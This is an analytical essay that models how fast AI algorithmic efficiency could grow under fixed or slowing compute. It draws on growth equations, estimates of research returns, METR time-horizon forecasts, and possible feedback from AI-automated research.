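Whitfill and Wu's equation for algorithmic progress was dA/dt = θ·A^φ·F^λ, where A is the efficiency of algorithms and F is research effort. If chips and researchers stay constant, so does F, and we can include it in the constant θ:

dA/dt = θ·A^φ

If φ is 1, A grows by the same percentage every year. If φ is 0, it grows by the same amount every year, which is a shrinking percentage of A. If φ is below 0, the yearly amount shrinks too. φ also includes the benefit of experiments needing less compute.

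To solve the equation for φ below 1, divide both sides by A^φ and integrate over time:

A(t)^(1−φ) = A(0)^(1−φ) + (1−φ)·θ·t

The initial growth rate is g = θ·A(0)^(φ−1). Dividing by A(0)^(1−φ) and taking the root gives

A(t) = A(0)·(1 + (1−φ)·g·t)^(1/(1−φ))

An initial pace of 3x a year means g = ln 3, or about 1.10. After five years with φ = 0, efficiency has risen by a factor of 1 + 5 × 1.10, or about 6.5. The table also includes a starting pace of 1.57x, the rate in the September 2026 experiment with small models.

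| Initial pace | φ | Gain after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | Annual pace at 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 1 (pace holds) | 3x | 243x | 59,000x | 3x |
| 3x | 0.5 | 2.4x | 14x | 42x | 1.34x |
| 3x | 0 | 2.1x | 6.5x | 12x | 1.18x |
| 1.57x | 1 (pace holds) | 1.57x | 9.5x | 91x | 1.57x |
| 1.57x | 0.5 | 1.5x | 4.5x | 11x | 1.24x |
| 1.57x | 0 | 1.45x | 3.3x | 5.5x | 1.15x |

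The starting pace matters less as time passes. At time t, the growth rate is g/(1 + (1−φ)·g·t), which approaches 1/((1−φ)·t) for any starting rate g. If φ = 0, fields that start at 3x and 1.57x a year are improving at almost the same pace five years later. For a long freeze on hardware, knowing φ is therefore more important than knowing the current rate of progress.

It would be hard to tell early on which path the field was following. If progress slowed just once, to a doubling every 13 months, algorithms would improve 1.9-fold in the first year, less than in either of the slowing cases that start at 3x. But they would improve 25-fold in five years and 600-fold in ten.

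### What is known about φ

The values 0 and 0.5 are illustrations, because nobody has measured φ on fixed hardware. But researchers have estimated the returns to research, r, from the growth of efficiency and research inputs in several fields. When growth is steady, r = λ/(1−φ), so φ = 1 − λ/r. The next table shows the φ implied by estimates of r collected in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. A λ of 0.5 assumes that parallel researchers often duplicate each other's work.

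| Field | Estimated r | φ if λ = 1 | φ if λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | −0.20 | 0.40 |
| Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| Computer vision, another estimate | 1.26 | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 0.47 | 0.74 |

These central values understate the uncertainty. For language models, r ranges from 1.07 to 3.21, so φ could be from 0.07 to 0.69 even if λ is 1. Ho and Whitfill's calculation for OpenAI, which counted both staff and compute as inputs, gave an r of about 0.96 and therefore a φ just below 0. All these estimates put φ below 1, which makes a gradual slowdown more likely than a steady lower rate.

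### If compute growth slows but doesn't stop

A gradual decline in compute growth is more likely than a sudden stop. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how such a decline would affect METR's "time horizon", the length of software task that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

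They assume that the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and that experimental compute is the only input to algorithmic research. The second assumption rules out a software intelligence explosion from the start. Under these assumptions, once compute has grown steadily for long enough, algorithms improve at a rate proportional to the growth rate of experimental compute. If training and experimental compute grow together, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to theirs, so halving the growth rate of compute would halve that of the horizon.

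Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. In both families, each tenfold increase in training compute made the horizon about 2.8 times as long. They don't consider this result decisive, because it covers only two families and the gains seemed to shrink slightly in the largest models.

The forecast is based on OpenAI's 2025 projection of its compute spending, which grows at close to the historical rate until about 2028 and then slows. It assumes that chips keep getting cheaper at the usual pace. In this scenario, AI systems reach 50% reliability on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. They reach 80% reliability on those tasks seven years later than if the trend had continued. Harder milestones are delayed more because the field passes the easier ones before compute growth slows. If the forecast also allows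 for shrinking returns to training compute, the delay for week-long tasks grows from two years to seven.

Adding human researchers to the model changed little. If the number of researchers kept growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute would cut the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The calculation seems to swap Ho and Whitfill's weights for labour and compute, but correcting this would only bring the result closer to 50%. By the same formula, stopping compute growth would cut the horizon's growth by around 90%. The remaining growth would be slow but steady, and would depend on the number of researchers continuing to rise.

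If compute stopped growing and staff stayed constant, the model's equation implies that algorithms would keep improving along the slowing curve derived above. The proportional rule would give zero progress, but it holds only once algorithms have adjusted to a new growth rate of compute. This adjustment takes months when compute is growing quickly, and longer and longer as its growth approaches zero.

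The forecast also depends on two trends that may have changed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites METR figures in which the horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with every 196 days over 2019–2025. OpenAI's spending commitments for 2026 are about three times its 2025 spending, and its 2025 projection may be out of date. The exact years are therefore less useful than the size of the delays.

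### When could chips, power or money become limiting?

The world's stock of AI computing power was still growing quickly in 2026. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate of 3.3-fold growth a year, or a doubling every seven months. They list electricity, capital and the growth of the wider economy as possible limits on this growth.

Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and cancellations over three years added up to $85 billion. But OpenAI alone has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, so the cancellations have probably slowed the growth of compute more than they have limited it.

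Money is a more predictable constraint. If OpenAI's spending tripled every year, it would exceed $1 trillion in 2029 and $4 trillion in 2030, more than a tenth of the current US economy. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI companies fund most of their spending with investment, not revenue. Growth could therefore slow well before 2030 if investors lost confidence. It could also continue longer if AI revenue grew fast enough to pay for more chips.

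Computing speed per dollar has risen about 1.3-fold a year, so compute would keep growing even if spending stayed constant. If compute growth fell from 3.3-fold to 1.3-fold a year, then under the proportional rule the horizon's doubling time would lengthen from seven months to about 32.

### When AI systems do the research

So far, research effort has stayed constant. With AI researchers, it could grow even on fixed hardware, because better algorithms let the same chips run more of them or make each one more capable. If research effort grows in proportion to A^m, the growth equation becomes

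dA/dt = θ·A^(φ+λm)

Progress accelerates if φ + λm is above 1. Below 1, it still slows down, but less than it would without AI researchers.

Eth and Davidson illustrate the difference with an imaginary group of AI researchers who each write one paper a month. The group starts with one researcher, and each time efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many. The first doubling takes two papers. If the next two take 6 and 18 papers, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows. If they take 3 and 4.5 papers, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months. The model then predicts infinitely many doublings within eight months, which is impossible, so physical limits or some other obstacle would have to slow progress at some point.

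In both cases, improvements get harder to find. Progress accelerates only if each doubling takes less than twice as much research as the one before, that is, if r is above 1. Eth and Davidson estimate an r of roughly 1 to 4 from data on image recognition, game-playing and other algorithms. The estimate includes upward adjustments for later training phases and new capabilities, which they think could each be worth up to a factor of two.

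They then lower the range to about 0.5–2 for fixed hardware, because historical progress relied on growing compute. They base this correction on judgement rather than data. It is milder than Ho and Whitfill's correction, which brought all their central estimates below 1.

Fixed hardware also limits how quickly developers can train new models. If each generation of automated researchers takes months to train, progress can't accelerate beyond that pace. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. With a 30-fold gain, for example, they could cut a two-month run to a third of its length and still have ten times as much effective compute. This would give up about a third of the gain on a logarithmic scale, so training time would still slow progress, but by less.

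Progress that eventually fizzles out could still be rapid at first. If automating research cuts the doubling time for algorithmic efficiency to one month and r is 0.7, each doubling takes about 35% longer than the last, but efficiency still grows about 30-fold in a little under a year. If hardware were frozen when research was automated, fast progress would therefore continue for about a year, whether or not it later died away.

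### How strong is the feedback loop now?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether AI was already contributing enough to research for self-sustaining acceleration. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year, so they assume that a 1% increase in research effort eventually makes algorithms 1% more efficient. That raises a model's score on Epoch AI's capability index by about 0.065 points. For the acceleration to sustain itself, this gain must raise research effort by at least another 1%, which is equivalent to about 15% for each full point on the index.

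They compare this threshold with a rough estimate for Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers faster. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over the 16 points, that gain is about 9% per point, compounded, which is below the threshold.

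A feedback loop of this strength would still speed up progress. With φ = 0 and λ = 1, it raises the exponent in the growth equation from 0 to about 0.56. If algorithms start out improving 3x a year, they would improve about 16-fold in five years, compared with 6.5-fold without AI's help.

The 9% is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated their gains, and making people more productive doesn't provide more compute for experiments. If labour has a one-third weight in research effort, as Ho and Whitfill assumed for OpenAI, a fourfold gain in labour multiplies total effort by only 1.6, or about 3% per point.

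However, an average can hide a recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last 8 of the 16 points, the gain would have been 19% per point over those 8, and the current loop would be above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think AI's contribution is growing, so they don't rule out acceleration in the near future.

The threshold also depends on how fast algorithms improve. With Ho's best guess of 10x a year, it falls to about 7%, which an estimate of 9% would exceed. With 1.57x a year, the rate measured at constant training budgets, it rises to around 40%. The lower rate is more relevant to fixed hardware, although it comes from very small models. On current evidence, the loop seems too weak to sustain an acceleration without more chips, but the inputs are so uncertain that this could easily be wrong.

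Acceleration could also be temporary if AI systems improve only some of the steps in training. Suppose two necessary steps each use half of the compute. If AI cuts the compute for one to almost zero but can't improve the other, total efficiency can at most double. Cunningham and colleagues call these temporary accelerations "growth spurts" and expect more of them where results are easy to check.

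### Better AI researchers or more of them

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) separates two ways AI progress could speed up research. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of inference compute. The paper's main result is that both must improve fast enough for progress to keep accelerating on fixed hardware.

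If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit research output. Under the paper's central assumption about how well tasks can replace each other, AI that does half of all research tasks can raise output at most about sixfold, however many copies run. At 90% of tasks, the limit is about 370-fold. If only capability improves, the same amount of AI labour has to cover more tasks, so a company whose chips do as much work as its human staff could at most double its research output.

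The paper estimates both returns from past growth, and each must be above 1. It estimates that efficiency grew about 2.5x a year by combining the falling price of running open-weight models with three estimates based on training. Dividing the logarithm of that figure by the growth rate of research staff gives returns of 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

The capability estimate is based on METR's time horizon and the lengths of METR's test tasks. By this calculation, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work, which gives returns of 3.45 (0.60 to 8.22). The estimate relies heavily on 96 test tasks being a good model of AI research, much of which takes longer and is harder to score than those tasks.

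Progress accelerated without limit in 49% of 200,000 simulations that used different values for the uncertain inputs. According to the paper, this share isn't the probability of an explosion. The share was zero among the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% among the fifth with the fastest. At the central estimate, reducing the returns to efficiency by 6% would prevent the acceleration.

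A plausible change in assumptions would eliminate that margin. The paper counts only staff as a research input, not experimental compute. If compute made up two thirds of past research effort, as in Ho and Whitfill's calculation, the same efficiency growth would imply returns of about 0.8. The model would then predict a slowdown, even before accounting for the loss of new chips for experiments.

### Scale-dependence could cut either way

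These models mostly treat algorithmic progress as a single multiplier on compute. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's simulation of how AI could affect the economy, does the same. Epoch AI acknowledges in the documentation that this approach ignores how gains vary with scale.

In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T)·T, where A is the level of algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 10, improving A from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100, but improving it further has no effect until T grows. In this case, even AI systems that invented brilliant new algorithms could not raise capability past this limit on fixed hardware.

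The evidence that past gains depended on scale doesn't imply a ceiling on progress with fixed compute, because the Transformer would still beat the LSTM at a constant training budget. Forethought argues only that most estimates of progress are too high for a world with constant compute.

But Forethought also gives an argument for faster progress. If each scale of compute makes a different set of improvements possible, progress at earlier scales is a poor guide to what researchers would find at later ones. A freeze at 10³² FLOP per training run could leave AI researchers with many useful algorithms that don't work at 10²⁷ FLOP.

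Cunningham and colleagues add that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected training runs to grow. Like Barnett, they think constant compute could shift research towards methods for small runs.

The timing of a freeze in compute could also matter. If it came soon after a large increase, researchers would have explored few of the methods that work at the new scale. Progress might stay fast for a few years while they explored more of them, then slow down, as it did in the NanoGPT speedrun and in mixed-integer solvers. A forecast based on those first years could therefore be too optimistic.

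Ho, writing for Epoch AI, also reaches a mixed conclusion. He thinks many analyses of a software intelligence explosion underestimate the rate of progress, which makes an explosion look less likely. But they also ignore scale-dependence, which makes it look more likely, and he doesn't know which error is larger.

### Signs of a plateau

Contests and experiments with fixed budgets could provide early evidence of a slowdown while the rest of the field keeps adding chips. The growth model predicts that with φ = 0, each doubling of efficiency would take twice as long as the last. If efficiency initially grows 3x a year, the first three doublings would take about 11, 22 and 44 months. With φ = 0.5, they would take about 9, 13 and 18 months.

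Growing gaps between records would fit this pattern, but they can have other causes. Contestants may lose interest or run out of published ideas to copy, as happened in the speedrun after its first eight months. Records also arrive irregularly, and the speedrun had a quiet half-year before progress resumed. To tell whether ideas are running out, we would also need to know how many hours and how much compute each improvement took. A new group of AI agents could hide a slowdown by finding improvements faster even as each one became harder to find.

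Researchers might also find that new methods help small models but not large ones. If this kept happening, it would suggest that they had used up most of the improvements that work at the largest scale. But researchers test small models far more often and tune them better, so they may be overlooking or mishandling methods that would work at larger sizes. With fixed hardware, they might also choose small training runs to fit in more experiments, so gains in small models could reflect a shift in focus.

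A third possible sign is that scores rise only when models use more inference compute. On fixed hardware this can't continue for long, because longer answers take chips away from training and experiments. Researchers could check by comparing old and new models with the same inference compute per question. But this comparison can miss progress if answers are kept short, because some training methods teach a model to make good use of long answers and help little with short ones. Longer inference can also produce better training data, so an apparent plateau may come before an improvement in training.

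Benchmarks can understate or overstate progress. Scores flatten as models approach 100%, even if the models are still improving at harder tasks. Distillation could also keep reducing the compute needed to match an existing model long after the best achievable capability had stopped rising.

It would help to repeat the September 2026 experiment every year, using the latest recipes and datasets at several fixed compute budgets. If the yearly gains shrank at every budget while researchers put in at least as much effort as before, the most likely explanation would be that algorithmic improvements were running out. A university could afford the small runs, but only the largest companies could afford runs near the frontier, where a plateau would matter most and be hardest to confirm.
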